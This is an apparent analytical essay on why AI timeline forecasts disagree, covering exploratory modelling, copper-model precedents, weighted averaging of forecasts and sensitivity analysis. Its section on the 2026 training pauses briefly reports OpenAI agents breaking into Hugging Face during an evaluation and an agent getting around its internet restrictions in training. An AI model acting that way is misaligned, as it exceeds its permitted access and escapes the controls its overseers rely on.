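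A fourth model, both regional and bottom-up, would have had more than 300 uncertain inputs. The researchers left it out because they couldn't have analysed it thoroughly.

In the 2012 study, Auping and colleagues ran each of the three models 1,000 times with Latin Hypercube sampling. In many runs of the top-down model, copper consumption declined and the price rose and fell sharply. Consumption was higher on average in the bottom-up model, so Auping and colleagues concluded that a top-down estimate may miss some of the copper that the energy transition will need. Consumption in the regional model had even more booms and busts. But each model had its own sample of inputs, so differences between their results could come from the inputs as well as the structure.

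Kwakkel, Auping and Pruyt dealt with part of this problem in a 2013 study that Auping includes in his thesis. They used a top-down model with 31 uncertain inputs and a bottom-up model with 57. The models had twelve of these inputs in common. They drew 2,500 combinations of values for those twelve and used them in both models, which made 5,000 runs in all. They drew a separate sample for each model's remaining inputs.

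They then looked for what caused sudden changes in the copper price. In the top-down model, one cause was the long time it takes to get permits for new smelters and refineries. Capacity did not stand out in the bottom-up model, even though its supply side was essentially the same. Price swings in that model were more likely if the world started with a large amount of copper in use, which later came back to the market as scrap. The combinations of inputs they identified covered only about half of the runs with sudden price changes.

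### Measuring the gap between two models

Auping, Pruyt and Kwakkel (2014) went further in *Dealing with Multiple Models in System Dynamics* and measured how far apart the matched runs were. They took the three models in pairs, gave both models in a pair the same values for their shared inputs, and compared the copper price at every time step. For models X and Y,

difference at one time step = (price in X − price in Y) ÷ price in X

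They ignored the sign and averaged the result over the whole run. The paper doesn't state how many pairs of runs they compared.

No pair of runs had prices within 1% of each other on average, and most pairs differed by more than 10%. Over 90% of the pairs comparing the regional and top-down models differed by more than 100%. The prices stayed close only when the market was nearly in equilibrium. Auping and colleagues conclude that model structure largely caused the medium and large differences, and that analysts facing uncertain issues may need to model more than one hypothesis.

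The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the percentages make it look. The paired runs matched only on the shared inputs, so some of each difference could have come from the inputs the models didn't share, as the researchers acknowledge. To find the causes, they examined the smallest, median and largest difference for each pair of models, nine comparisons in all. Structure seemed to matter in several. In one, the price in the regional model stayed low for about two-thirds of the run and then rose sharply, because a market divided into regions was slow to react to the coming shortage. Nine comparisons can show that structure sometimes matters a great deal, but not what share of the overall difference it explains.

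A stricter test would be to hold the shared inputs fixed, redraw the other inputs many times, and measure how much the price varies within one model. If it varies much less than the price differs between models, structure must be the main cause of that difference.

The measure also has flaws, which Auping and his co-authors acknowledge. A low price in model X inflates the result. If the price is 50 in X and 100 in Y, the difference is 100%, but if the prices are swapped, it is 50%. This accounts for some of the large differences in the regional model, where low prices were common. Differences in timing can also inflate the result. If two models both produce a price that alternates between 50 and 150, but one is high while the other is low, their average difference is 133%, even though the cycles are otherwise identical.

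A comparison of AI forecasts can avoid both flaws by measuring the gap between two dates in years. However, two models can disagree even when their results are similar. In the median comparison of the bottom-up and top-down models, the two copper prices followed fairly similar paths for different reasons. In the top-down model, copper users switched to substitutes so quickly that demand collapsed, whereas in the bottom-up model they switched at different times for different uses. A government that wanted to influence the price would need to know which of these was happening, and it couldn't learn that from the price alone.

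Kwakkel, Auping and Pruyt's *Comparing Behavioral Dynamics Across Models* (2014) compares runs by their pattern over time instead of the distance between them at each moment, and reaches a milder conclusion. For some outcomes, the choice between a top-down and a bottom-up model of copper made no difference. For others, it mattered only under specific assumptions about the remaining uncertainties. The two conclusions are compatible, since models can produce different exact prices but the same pattern of booms and crashes.

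The choice of model structure can matter less than the choice of nonlinear functions within the model, as Erling Moxnes found when he compared two fishery models in 2005. Auping and colleagues, who cite this result, add that models with different functions in important places are arguably different models.

### Where the copper analogy fails

The copper models had much more in common than the two kinds of AI forecast do. The bottom-up and regional models are expanded versions of the top-down model, and in the 2013 study the researchers could list twelve inputs that two of their models shared. The two invented AI forecasts share none, so an analyst would have no inputs to set to the same values and could not explain any difference between the dates. The analyst first has to work out which unknown facts about the world ought to affect both forecasts.

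"Top-down" and "bottom-up" also mean something different in the copper studies. The world's annual copper use is the sum of its use in cars, buildings and everything else, so two correct models would have to agree on the total, however they arrived at it. Nothing similar connects effective compute to a list of abilities. Nobody knows how many OOM it takes to give an AI system a reliable long-term memory, and compute alone might not be enough.

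Modellers can also check their equations against a long record of copper prices and production. An AI milestone happens once, and it hasn't happened yet. Forecasters can check intermediate results such as time horizons, but a model could predict these correctly and still be wrong about how far away the milestone is.

The design of the copper studies can still be used to compare AI forecasts. An analyst can give two models the same assumptions wherever they overlap, vary the rest separately, and examine individual pairs of runs to see why they diverge. But the copper results can't be used to estimate how much of the disagreement about AI comes from model structure.

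### Averaging the models instead

Many forecasters combine rival models by weighting each one and averaging the results. Epoch AI did this in its 2023 literature review. Eight staff members each divided weight among five models, according to how likely they thought each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially right.

| Model | What the forecaster extrapolates | Chance of transformative AI by 2050 | Average weight | Lowest and highest weight |
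|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Anchors | Growth in compute | 47% | 0.50 | 0.14–0.83 |
| Semi-informative priors | The record of AI research, which has not yet succeeded | 11% | 0.28 | 0.08–0.50 |
| Phase transitions | How often the economy has moved to a new mode of production | 8% | 0.16 | 0.04–0.29 |
| Insights | The number of major discoveries still missing | 8% | 0.03 | 0–0.15 |
| Whole brain emulation | The arrival of the technologies needed to simulate a brain | 25% | 0.03 | 0–0.07 |

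The last model is a bottom-up forecast that uses the parallel rule. It estimates when there would be enough computing power, money, brain-scanning technology and knowledge of neuroscience, and takes the latest of the four dates. It treats the four as independent, although progress in scanning would probably speed up neuroscience.

The averaged probability is

P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + w₅P₅

where each w is a weight and each P is one model's probability. With the figures in the table, this gives 29% by 2050. Epoch AI fitted a smooth curve to each model's results before averaging and got 27%, with 8% by 2030, 54% by 2100 and a median of 2089. These numbers are years out of date, but the method is still in use, for instance in the AI Futures Project's weighted mixture.

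#### The case for averaging

Decision-makers need to know how likely the outcomes are. For example, a government programme might cost $1 billion and save $10 billion if transformative AI arrives by 2050, but be worthless otherwise. It would pay for itself on average if the chance of arrival by then were above 10%. Decision-makers can use the 27% estimate to judge whether to fund the programme, but they can't do this with a list of conditional results.

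Epoch AI also justifies the formula mathematically. If exactly one of the models has the right assumptions, the total probability is the average of the probabilities the models give, weighted by each model's chance of being the right one.

That condition is hard to meet. All five models could be wrong, but their weights add up to one, which leaves no probability for that case. Cotra's weights for her anchors do leave some. More than one model could also be partly right, since growth in compute and the number of missing discoveries might both affect the date. Finally, the models don't all forecast the same milestone. Epoch AI warns about this and notes that the brain emulation model doesn't forecast transformative AI directly.

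#### The case against

The model weights are as contested as the forecasts. One staff member gave Biological Anchors a weight of 0.14, and another at the same small organisation gave it 0.83. Averaging the models with the first person's weights gives a 16% chance by 2050 and a median after 2100. Using the second person's weights gives a 41% chance by 2050 and a median before 2100.

Epoch AI warns that the result is even more sensitive to the method of averaging than to the weights. To combine people's overall judgements, as opposed to models, it used a geometric average of the odds, which raises each forecaster's odds to the power of their weight and multiplies the results. Applying this method to the five models would give 24% by 2050 instead of 29%. The median is less stable. Averaging the five median dates instead of the probabilities would give a date after 2100, and how long after would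 depend largely on the models with medians far in the future.

An average also hides whether models disagree and why. If one model gives 90% and another gives 10%, equal weights produce 50%, the same result as when both models give 50%. Finding out which model is right would be well worth doing in the first case, because it would move the probability by 40 points, but it would not change the probability in the second.

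Publishing the separate results as well, as Epoch AI did, shows that the models disagree, but not which assumption causes the disagreement. Defenders of averaging can also reply that readers still need weights when none are given. A reader who sees two dates and no weights will probably favour one anyway, perhaps for worse reasons than an expert would.

#### Deciding without an agreed probability

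Lempert and colleagues think planners should ask which actions today fit their long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper et al., 2013) presents a method built on this idea, robust decision making, as an alternative to planning around a best-estimate future. Planners who use it look for choices that work acceptably across many plausible futures.

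The imaginary government programme shows how much this can help. The lowest probability produced by any of the eight staff members' weights is 16%, so anyone who accepted one of those sets of weights would fund the programme at $1 billion, even if they disagreed about the date. If the programme cost $3 billion, the probability would have to be above 30%. Only three of the eight sets of weights would then support funding it, so people would have to debate the weights.

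Robust choices can also be expensive. A plan that copes with both transformative AI in 2028 and its absence in 2100 will cost more than a plan for either case alone. A planner who drops one case to save money is implicitly judging how probable it is.

Exploratory modelling is better than averaging for finding out why two forecasts differ, and it makes sense to use it first. Decision-makers who then need a single probability can still average the forecasts, with some idea of which assumptions their choice of weights depends on.

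### Exploratory modelling of AI so far

AI forecasters already do parts of exploratory modelling. Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project run their models many times with random inputs, though they interpret the results as probabilities. Kokotajlo and Kwa each varied the assumptions of one model. Lifland and Jurkovic ran their two AI 2027 methods side by side but did not match the runs. None of these forecasters ran a compute forecast and a capability build together with the same values for the parameters they share.

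A 2026 proposal for using the method in AI governance reports seeing no computational exploratory modelling in that field, despite a growing number of scenarios and probabilistic forecasts. This is one person's impression, so examples may exist. The proposal calls for software that would generate tens of thousands of futures, including shocks such as a blockade of Taiwan, so that policy organisations could find the circumstances in which their plans would fail. This is a different purpose from comparing forecasts. The proposal acknowledges that organisations relying on the same model could all overlook the same things.

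The work involved is one reason why people might not have tried it. Auping found that building several models took much more time than building one, and that the number of results could overwhelm the analyst. His clients often found the work hard to follow, and some other modellers saw his failure to settle on one best structure as a lack of rigour. That last complaint is weak when the evidence doesn't favour one structure, because choosing one anyway would only hide the uncertainty.

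Computing power should be a minor problem for AI forecasts, whose models can be as small as Kwa's. TU Delft's EMA Workbench, the free software used in the copper studies, already handles the sampling and can run several models over the inputs they share. Most of the work would be deciding what those shared inputs are.

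## Whether both forecasts can represent the same uncertainties

A shared uncertainty is an unknown fact that should affect both forecasts, and an input is the number that represents that fact in one model. For example, an earthquake that stopped most of Taiwan's chip production for a year should delay almost any AI milestone, whatever method a forecaster used to date it. A compute forecast represents the number of chips AI companies will have as a growth rate in FLOP, while a forecast based on a list of missing abilities may represent it only as longer development times for those abilities, or not at all. An analyst comparing two models should first identify the unknown facts that affect both, then look for the inputs that represent them in each model.

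A model can represent an uncertainty if one of its inputs stands for that fact and changing the input changes the result. When an analyst compares two models, a shared uncertainty usually falls into one of three cases:

1. Both models have a direct input for it. The analyst gives both inputs the same value, after converting the units if necessary.
2. One model needs a translation. It has no input for the fact itself, but the fact would change the correct value of some other input. A shortage of chips for experiments would slow the discovery of better algorithms, for example, so the analyst can lower the rate of algorithmic progress.
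3. One model cannot express it. No input stands for the fact, and changing the other inputs would not have the right effect.

The second case needs a limit, because an analyst could "translate" anything by adjusting some number until the date looked right. A translation is only useful if the analyst can estimate the new value without looking at the date it produces. It must also match the timing of the original effect, so a growth rate that stays constant throughout a run can't represent an effect that begins halfway through.

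### Misleading names

Matching inputs by name can cause serious errors. The slowdown factor in Epoch AI's Direct Approach describes how much worse human judges are than an ideal judge at spotting a machine's writing, not a delay in AI development, as the name might suggest. Raising it makes the forecast earlier, because a judge who is easier to fool will accept a less accurate model. Doubling the factor from 53 to 106 cuts the compute requirement about a hundredfold, before Epoch AI's later adjustments.

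Forecasts also use "algorithmic progress" for different quantities, which is easier to miss. In the Direct Approach it is a rate in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, so a value of 1 means algorithms become ten times as efficient every year. In the benchmarks-and-gaps method that Lifland and Jurkovic used for AI 2027, it is a pace relative to 2024, so a value of 1 means progress continues at its 2024 pace. The AI Futures Model uses the term "software efficiency" for nearly the same thing.

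Forecasters can also classify the same input differently. Epoch AI attributes a gain of up to 250-fold to specialised hardware, and includes in that figure quantisation, the use of less precise numbers so that arithmetic takes fewer computing resources. Another forecaster might reasonably count quantisation as an algorithmic improvement. Combining one forecaster's hardware trend with the other's algorithmic trend could then count the same gain twice.

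Even one forecaster's documentation may give two values for the same input. In the main text of the Direct Approach, spending on the largest training run grows by 146% to 246% a year, but in the technical appendix the mean growth is 62.7%. The appendix value matches the range that Epoch AI used before it updated the forecast in October 2023. Without a ceiling on spending, the difference amounts to almost two orders of magnitude of compute over seven years. The appendix also uses a maximum function where the text describes a cap, which would give chips the full 250-fold gain immediately. An analyst should therefore take the values from the code and use the documentation to work out what they mean.

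### Seven uncertainties in three models

The table applies the three cases to the Direct Approach, benchmarks-and-gaps and the AI Futures Model.

| Uncertainty | Direct Approach | Benchmarks-and-gaps | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute supply | Direct: spending and FLOP per dollar | Direct once AI saturates RE-Bench; translation before that | Direct: projected compute |
| Algorithmic progress | Direct: yearly rate and ceiling | Direct: pace relative to 2024 | Translation: inputs to research |
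| Distance to the milestone | Direct: required FLOP | Direct: months for each gap | Direct: required effective compute |
| Limits on experiment compute | Translation: slower algorithmic progress | Translation: smaller speed-up from AI | Direct: supply of experiment compute and how far labour can replace it |
| AI speeding up AI research | Not expressible | Direct: speed-up at the start and at the milestone | Direct: automation of coding and research taste |
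| Gap between benchmarks and real work | Translation: harder imitation test | Direct: the list of gaps | Translation: longer required time horizon |
| Deliberate slowdowns | Translation for a lasting cap; no input for a temporary pause | Translation for slower compute growth; no input for a temporary pause | Translation: lower projected compute |

A chip shortage can lengthen the time it takes to cross the gaps in benchmarks-and-gaps, because half of the progress in that model comes from compute. However, Lifland and Jurkovic enter the date when AI saturates RE-Bench as a range of years, so a shortage before that date has no effect on the forecast unless the forecaster enters a later range.

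Epoch AI's model draws a rate of algorithmic progress for each run and keeps it until progress approaches a ceiling. The AI Futures Model instead calculates the rate from the amount of research that companies do. An analyst therefore can't fix both rates at 0.5 OOM a year without disconnecting the research loop in the AI Futures Model, but could reasonably choose research inputs that give 0.5 OOM a year today and let the two models diverge from there.

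**Distance to the milestone.** All three models have an input for how much progress AI systems still need, but there is no agreed way to convert between the units. Lifland's gaps add up to 42.5 months of progress at the 2024 pace. That is about 3.5 OOM if effective compute was growing by 1 OOM a year in 2024, or 4.6 OOM if it was growing by 1.3 OOM a year. The conversion also assumes that growth in effective compute would close the gaps, which the two kinds of forecaster disagree about.

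**Limits on experiment compute.** The Direct Approach counts only the compute for a single training run, so it leaves out the compute researchers use for experiments. An analyst can allow for a steady shortage by lowering the rate of algorithmic progress, and in benchmarks-and-gaps by reducing the speed-up from AI. The AI Futures Model can also make research slow down when compute runs short, which neither adjustment does.

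The timing condition rules out translating the way AI speeds up AI research into the Direct Approach. A higher constant rate of algorithmic progress would bring the forecast date forward, but it would also speed up progress in the years before AI was of much help to researchers, and the rate would not rise as AI improved.

**The gap between benchmarks and real work.** Benchmarks-and-gaps is designed mainly to estimate the gap between benchmark performance and real work. In the AI Futures Model, a forecaster who distrusts METR's tidy tasks can require a longer time horizon, or can set the requirement from coding uplift or revenue instead. The Direct Approach uses no benchmark, but a sceptic could still doubt that writing like a scientist is the same as doing science. Epoch AI bases its imitation test on the length of scientific papers, which it estimates at about 5,600 tokens on average, and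 its central value for the test is almost four papers' worth of text. The sceptic could demand ten times as much convincing text, which would add 6.5 OOM to the calculated requirement. But nobody has evidence that ten times is the right correction, so this is a weak way to represent the doubt.

Two models with different equations can therefore share some uncertainties, though fewer than their common terms suggest. The Direct Approach and benchmarks-and-gaps both have inputs for the first three rows, but compute supply is the only one whose units an analyst can convert between the models without first settling part of their disagreement.

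### Varying the common inputs or all of them

Having matched the inputs, an analyst can vary only those that every model has (the intersection) or every input of every model (the union).

The intersection makes it easier to attribute a difference to structure, because both models get the same assumptions and everything else stays fixed. But the result depends on the fixed values the analyst chose. If the Direct Approach and benchmarks-and-gaps share only the first three rows of the table, the speed-up from AI stays at one value, such as Lifland's 8.5, in every run. The comparison can't show what would happen at 2.5 or 40, the ends of his 80% range.

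The union includes those cases, but the models then no longer vary for the same reasons. The speed-up would spread out the dates from benchmarks-and-gaps and leave those from the Direct Approach unchanged. The Direct Approach forecast might then look more certain only because it leaves out an uncertainty.

The copper studies provide precedents for both. In 2012 Auping and colleagues varied every uncertain input of each model, from 112 in the top-down model to 178 in the regional one. In 2014 Auping and colleagues compared matched runs, which is closer to the intersection.

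An analyst comparing AI forecasts could start by varying only the inputs that both models share, then add each model's own inputs one at a time. If the gap between the forecast dates changes a lot once the AI speed-up also varies, the first result depended on the value at which the speed-up was fixed. Varying every input from the start would give a more complete picture, but the result would be harder to interpret.

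#### What the software does

Kwakkel (2017), in *The Exploratory Modeling Workbench*, explains that the TU Delft software can use either the intersection or the union. It treats each model as a function:

M = f(X, L)

X stands for the factors outside the decision-maker's control, L for the available policy levers, and M for the outcomes of interest. The model can be a spreadsheet, a Python program or something more elaborate, as long as it takes inputs and returns outcomes.

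The union is off by default in the main function for running experiments (EMA Workbench's *evaluators*) but on by default in a lower-level function for drawing the samples (EMA Workbench's *samplers*). This makes the setting easy to get wrong, so anyone comparing two forecasts should choose it explicitly and report the choice.

The software can't detect whether two inputs represent the same fact, so the analyst has to decide that "software efficiency" and "algorithmic progress" belong together and that the two slowdowns don't. Some tools can then help. EMA Workbench's *parameters* lists a separate field for the variables that an input controls inside a model, so the input and the variable can have different names. Kwakkel also describes a wrapper, a layer of code between the Workbench and the model. The analyst could put the conversions there, so that one draw of 0.8 OOM a year goes into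 the Direct Approach unchanged and into benchmarks-and-gaps as a multiple of the 2024 pace.

A switch of the kind Kwakkel suggests for structural uncertainties can also let a model represent an uncertainty that it otherwise couldn't. For example, someone could add an optional research loop to the Direct Approach and publish the forecast dates with and without it.

### A common scale for capability

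Even with the same inputs, the models produce different intermediate results before they forecast a date. One calculates effective compute for each year, and the other calculates which gaps AI has crossed. A common scale of capability would let an analyst compare the two forecast paths before either reaches its milestone.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a scale from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models have taken only some of the tests, so Ho and colleagues estimate the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together:

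score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability on that benchmark. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When C equals D, the score is 50%. To score 80%, a model's capability has to exceed the difficulty by ln 4 ÷ α, or about 1.39 ÷ α.

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, because adding the same number to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does halving every α while doubling every C and D. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index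 and keeps adding data to it.

The scale is useful for comparing forecasts because it doesn't use training compute or release dates as inputs. Building the scale from compute would mean assuming that the top-down forecaster was right. Instead, an analyst can fit capability against effective compute and see how close the relationship is.

#### Connecting the forecasts to the scale

The AI Futures Model is the easiest to connect, because it can use time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to the horizons that METR's researchers had measured:

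time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The result is in minutes, judging by the three hours it gives for GPT-5. A forecaster who thinks the milestone needs a time horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, can solve for C and get 4.41. Reaching that value from GPT-5's level would take 3.2 years at 0.55 units a year.

Benchmarks-and-gaps would need a benchmark for each gap. If a test of working without feedback had a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2, a model would need a capability of about 3.7 to score 80% on it. The analyst could then compare the year the bottom-up forecaster expects that gap to close with the year the compute trend reaches 3.7. But no such benchmarks existed when Lifland and Jurkovic published the list of gaps.

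Connecting the Direct Approach would take more extrapolation. It requires a prediction error far smaller than any existing model's, and nobody knows what capability score would correspond to that error.

#### Limits of the scale

The scale's main weakness is its assumption that one number can describe each model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but wanted to see how well the simplest version worked. It works fairly well on average, and its predictions explain 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. But Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. Several also do worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models do better.

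This matters more for a bottom-up forecast than for a top-down one. A bottom-up forecaster lists abilities separately because AI might acquire one and still lack another. A model could be excellent at coding and have no long-term memory, yet its single score on the scale would imply that it could pass any memory test of matching difficulty. If all abilities depend on one number, the gaps can close only in order of difficulty, which rules out the independent delays that can make a bottom-up forecast later. The common scale therefore favours the top-down view, even though it was built without data on compute.

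The scale is also least reliable near the milestone. Few models do well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, so little data shows where those benchmarks' S-shaped curves begin to rise. Ho and colleagues think that the method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. An analyst who used them to place the remaining gaps would probably put the gaps too far away, and would miss any gap that no benchmark tests.

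The formula for time horizons explains 85% of the variation in their logarithms, but it comes from models whose horizons were at most a few hours, so using it for a year-long task is a large extrapolation. The units can also cause confusion. Ho and colleagues project a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028 and give the equivalent horizon as 17 weeks, while the formula gives about 1,900 hours. That is closer to 17 weeks of 168 hours than to 17 working weeks of 40 hours. A forecaster who mistook 168-hour weeks for working weeks would understate the horizon fourfold.

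Comparing the forecasts on this scale is still better than comparing their final dates, provided that the analyst also compares a few abilities separately. The two forecasts could agree on the overall score in 2027 but disagree about memory, and the common scale would not show that disagreement.

### The pauses of 2026

The three cases assume that at least one model represents the uncertainty. If neither does, comparing the models won't reveal the omission. The 2026 training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are a good test because they could affect progress but weren't caused by a shortage of money, chips or ideas.

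In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then put reinforcement learning aimed at deployment on hold for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

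An agent in an OpenAI training run got around its internet restrictions on 20 September. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the company would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

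None of the three models has an input for this. They differ in what would happen if someone tried to add one:

- In the Direct Approach, the date depends only on when enough effective compute becomes available. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause and the pause ends before the requirement is met, the forecast date doesn't move at all. The model also advances a year at a time, so it has no way to show an interruption of two weeks.
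- In benchmarks-and-gaps, the remaining work is a number of months. A three-month halt to all progress would delay the milestone by three months. A halt that affected only the half of progress that comes from compute would cost about half as much.
- In the AI Futures Model, someone could lower the projected compute for a few months or delay a training run. The company would get its next model later, so AI would help its researchers less in the meantime. The cost of the pause would depend on how much that help was worth and on whether researchers could keep experimenting with the older models.

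The same three-month pause could therefore delay one forecast by three months and leave another unchanged, even though both models omit pauses. The analyst would have to decide which activities a pause stops. The pauses in August covered some training, but companies could still buy chips and look for better algorithms. The Direct Approach could, however, roughly represent a ten-year government ban on large training runs by lowering its ceiling on spending.

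The effect of a pause also depends on rival companies. All three forecasting models predict when the first system will reach a milestone, so a pause by the leading company delays that date only until a rival gets there. In late 2025, the ten most capable AI models on Ho and colleagues' scale were within about 0.2 units of each other, or four and a half months of progress. If the gap between companies is still that small, one company's pause can delay the first arrival by only a few months, unless its competitors also stop. A forecasting model that follows a single leading company has no input for its competitors.

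The short pauses probably made little difference to any forecast whose range spans decades. They matter more as evidence that developers don't always train as fast as they can. They also followed incidents involving very capable agents, which suggests that pauses become more likely as AI improves. If so, omitting pauses affects the earliest dates most, because pauses would be most likely in the runs with the fastest progress.

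#### As fast as technically feasible

The AI Futures forecasters assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. In Kwakkel's terms, they treat a slowdown as a policy lever and assume that no one uses it. This makes sense for readers who might influence whether a slowdown happens. A government considering a pause wants to know what will happen without one, and a forecast that already included the pause would be confusing.

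For someone who only wants to know when the milestone will arrive, a deliberate slowdown is one more uncertainty. Let a forecaster give a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown, and only a 10% chance of arrival by then if it happens, the overall chance is

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%

A forecaster whose median is 2027 assuming no pause in AI development would have a later median after allowing for pauses, even with the same view of the technology. Metaculus users have to allow for pauses, so if their forecast is later than 2027, they might be more pessimistic about AI progress, or they might just expect governments to intervene.

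Excluding deliberate slowdowns doesn't invalidate the forecast, but any model compared with it needs the same condition. Lifland and Jurkovic also exclude them from benchmarks-and-gaps. Epoch AI states no such condition for the Direct Approach, but its spending projection extrapolates a trend from 2015 to 2022, which can't reflect the pauses of 2026. In effect, all three forecasts assume that developers don't deliberately slow down.

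### When agreement means little

Because all three models leave out pauses, they could agree on a date and all be too early. Training data may be another shared omission. The Direct Approach's scaling law includes the number of tokens, but the model only checks whether developers can afford the compute, not whether enough text exists. Benchmarks-and-gaps divides progress between compute and algorithms, with no separate share for data. In the AI Futures Model, Lifland allowed for a possible data shortage by adjusting the date the model had calculated.

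Shared evidence causes a similar problem. Benchmarks-and-gaps and the AI Futures Model both rely on METR's tests, and Lifland worked on both. If those tests overstate what AI can do in real work, both forecasts may be too early for the same reason. Converting a forecast to the common scale with the time-horizon formula reuses the same measurements, so the conversion isn't an independent check.

Agreement between two models is stronger evidence that they are sound if unsound models would rarely agree. Suppose two sound models would give dates within two years of each other 90% of the time. If two unsound models with unrelated errors would do so only 10% of the time, agreement multiplies the odds that the models are sound by nine. If shared data and omissions would make two unsound models agree 80% of the time, agreement multiplies those odds by only about 1.1.

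The Direct Approach is more independent of the other two, since it doesn't use METR's tests. Its median of 2029 matches the date for full automation of coding that the AI Futures Model gave in December 2025 with Kokotajlo's values. But the Direct Approach's date is for AI that could transform the economy, while the AI Futures Model's is for AI that could replace a company's programmers. If transforming the economy is harder, the two forecasts disagree about how quickly AI will progress, even though their dates match.

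## Finding the assumptions that drive the disagreement

To find out why two forecasts disagree, an analyst has to track how each assumption changes the gap between their dates. This effect can be very different from the assumption's effect on either date. For example, a chip shortage could push back the dates from a compute forecast and a capability build by the same two years. The delay would matter to anyone waiting for the milestone, but it would explain none of the gap.

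### Sixteen runs of two small models

This example is illustrative and all its inputs are invented. Both models calculate the number of years until the same milestone.

In Model T, which is top-down, the milestone is *R* orders of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute away, where *R* is 4 or 8. Training compute grows by 0.7 OOM per year, and better algorithms add *a* OOM per year, where *a* is 0.5 or 0.8. In Model B, which is bottom-up, the missing abilities will take *g* years of work at today's pace, where *g* is 2.5 or 7.

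In half of the runs there is also a slowdown: after year 2, training compute grows by only 0.2 OOM a year. Effective compute in T then grows by 0.2 + a instead of 0.7 + a. Model B has no compute in it, so the analyst translates the slowdown by multiplying the pace of work after year 2 by

(0.2 + a) ÷ (0.7 + a)

which is 0.58 when a is 0.5 and 0.67 when a is 0.8. This assumes that work on the missing abilities slows in proportion to effective compute.

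In the run with R = 8, g = 7, a = 0.5 and a slowdown, T's date is about 0.6 years earlier than B's. In T, the first two years cover 2.4 OOM at 1.2 a year, and the remaining 5.6 OOM take eight years at 0.7 a year, so the milestone is ten years away. In B, developers finish two years of work before the slowdown. The other five years of work take 5 ÷ 0.58, or about 8.6 years, so the milestone is about 10.6 years away.

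Four inputs with two values each give 16 combinations. In the table, a positive difference means that T gives the later date, and bold marks a difference of more than three years. The last three columns are for the runs with a slowdown.

| R | g | a | T | B | T − B | T, slowdown | B, slowdown | T − B, slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.33 | 2.50 | 0.83 | 4.29 | 2.86 | 1.43 |
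| 4 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.67 | 2.50 | 0.17 | 3.00 | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.5 | 3.33 | 7.00 | **−3.67** | 4.29 | 10.57 | **−6.29** |
| 4 | 7 | 0.8 | 2.67 | 7.00 | **−4.33** | 3.00 | 9.50 | **−6.50** |
| 8 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 6.67 | 2.50 | **4.17** | 10.00 | 2.86 | **7.14** |
| 8 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 5.33 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 7.00 | 2.75 | **4.25** |
| 8 | 7 | 0.5 | 6.67 | 7.00 | −0.33 | 10.00 | 10.57 | −0.57 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.8 | 5.33 | 7.00 | −1.67 | 7.00 | 9.50 | −2.50 |

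The slowdown delays both forecasts by about 1.6 years on average. But the average difference between them moves by only 0.1 years, from −0.25 to −0.35, and the slowdown doesn't change which forecast is later in any row. The slowdown therefore matters for predicting when the milestone will arrive, but it explains little about why one forecaster is more optimistic than the other.

The slowdown does make existing disagreements bigger. The average absolute difference rises from 2.25 to 3.6 years. A slowdown that begins after year 2 barely changes a forecast of two and a half years but adds several years to a forecast of seven, so it delays the later forecast more.

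### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's result depends on each of its inputs. The simplest version changes one input at a time and averages the effect over all the settings of the others:

| Change | Effect on T | Effect on B | Effect on T − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R from 4 to 8 | +3.9 | 0 | +3.9 |
| g from 2.5 to 7 | 0 | +5.9 | −5.9 |
| a from 0.5 to 0.8 | −1.6 | −0.3 | −1.3 |
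| Slowdown | +1.6 | +1.7 | −0.1 |

Algorithmic progress and the slowdown change T by the same amount on average, in opposite directions, but they affect the gap between the models differently. B measures work at today's pace, so a higher a shortens B's forecast only by reducing the slowdown, while the slowdown affects both models.

An average can hide an interaction, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. With a = 0.5, the slowdown raises the difference by 3.0 years when R = 8 and g = 2.5, but lowers it by 2.6 years when R = 4 and g = 7. These effects nearly cancel in the average.

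Analysts measure interactions by dividing up the variance of the result, which is its average squared distance from the mean. *Sensitivity Analysis*, a chapter of an online guide to exploratory modelling, distinguishes two measures. An input's first-order effect is the share of the variance that comes from it alone. Its total-order effect also includes every interaction that involves the input. For T − B, the first-order effects are 63% for g, 28% for R, 3% for a and less than 0.1% for the slowdown. The remaining 6% comes from interactions. The slowdown's total-order effect is about 5%, so nearly all of the interactions involve it. The slowdown can widen the gap by three years, but an analyst who looked only at first-order effects would drop it from the study.

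These shares rank the inputs but don't show which input values make the disagreement large. *Sensitivity Analysis* calls ranking the inputs "factor prioritisation" and finding those values "factor mapping".

### Searching for the runs that disagree

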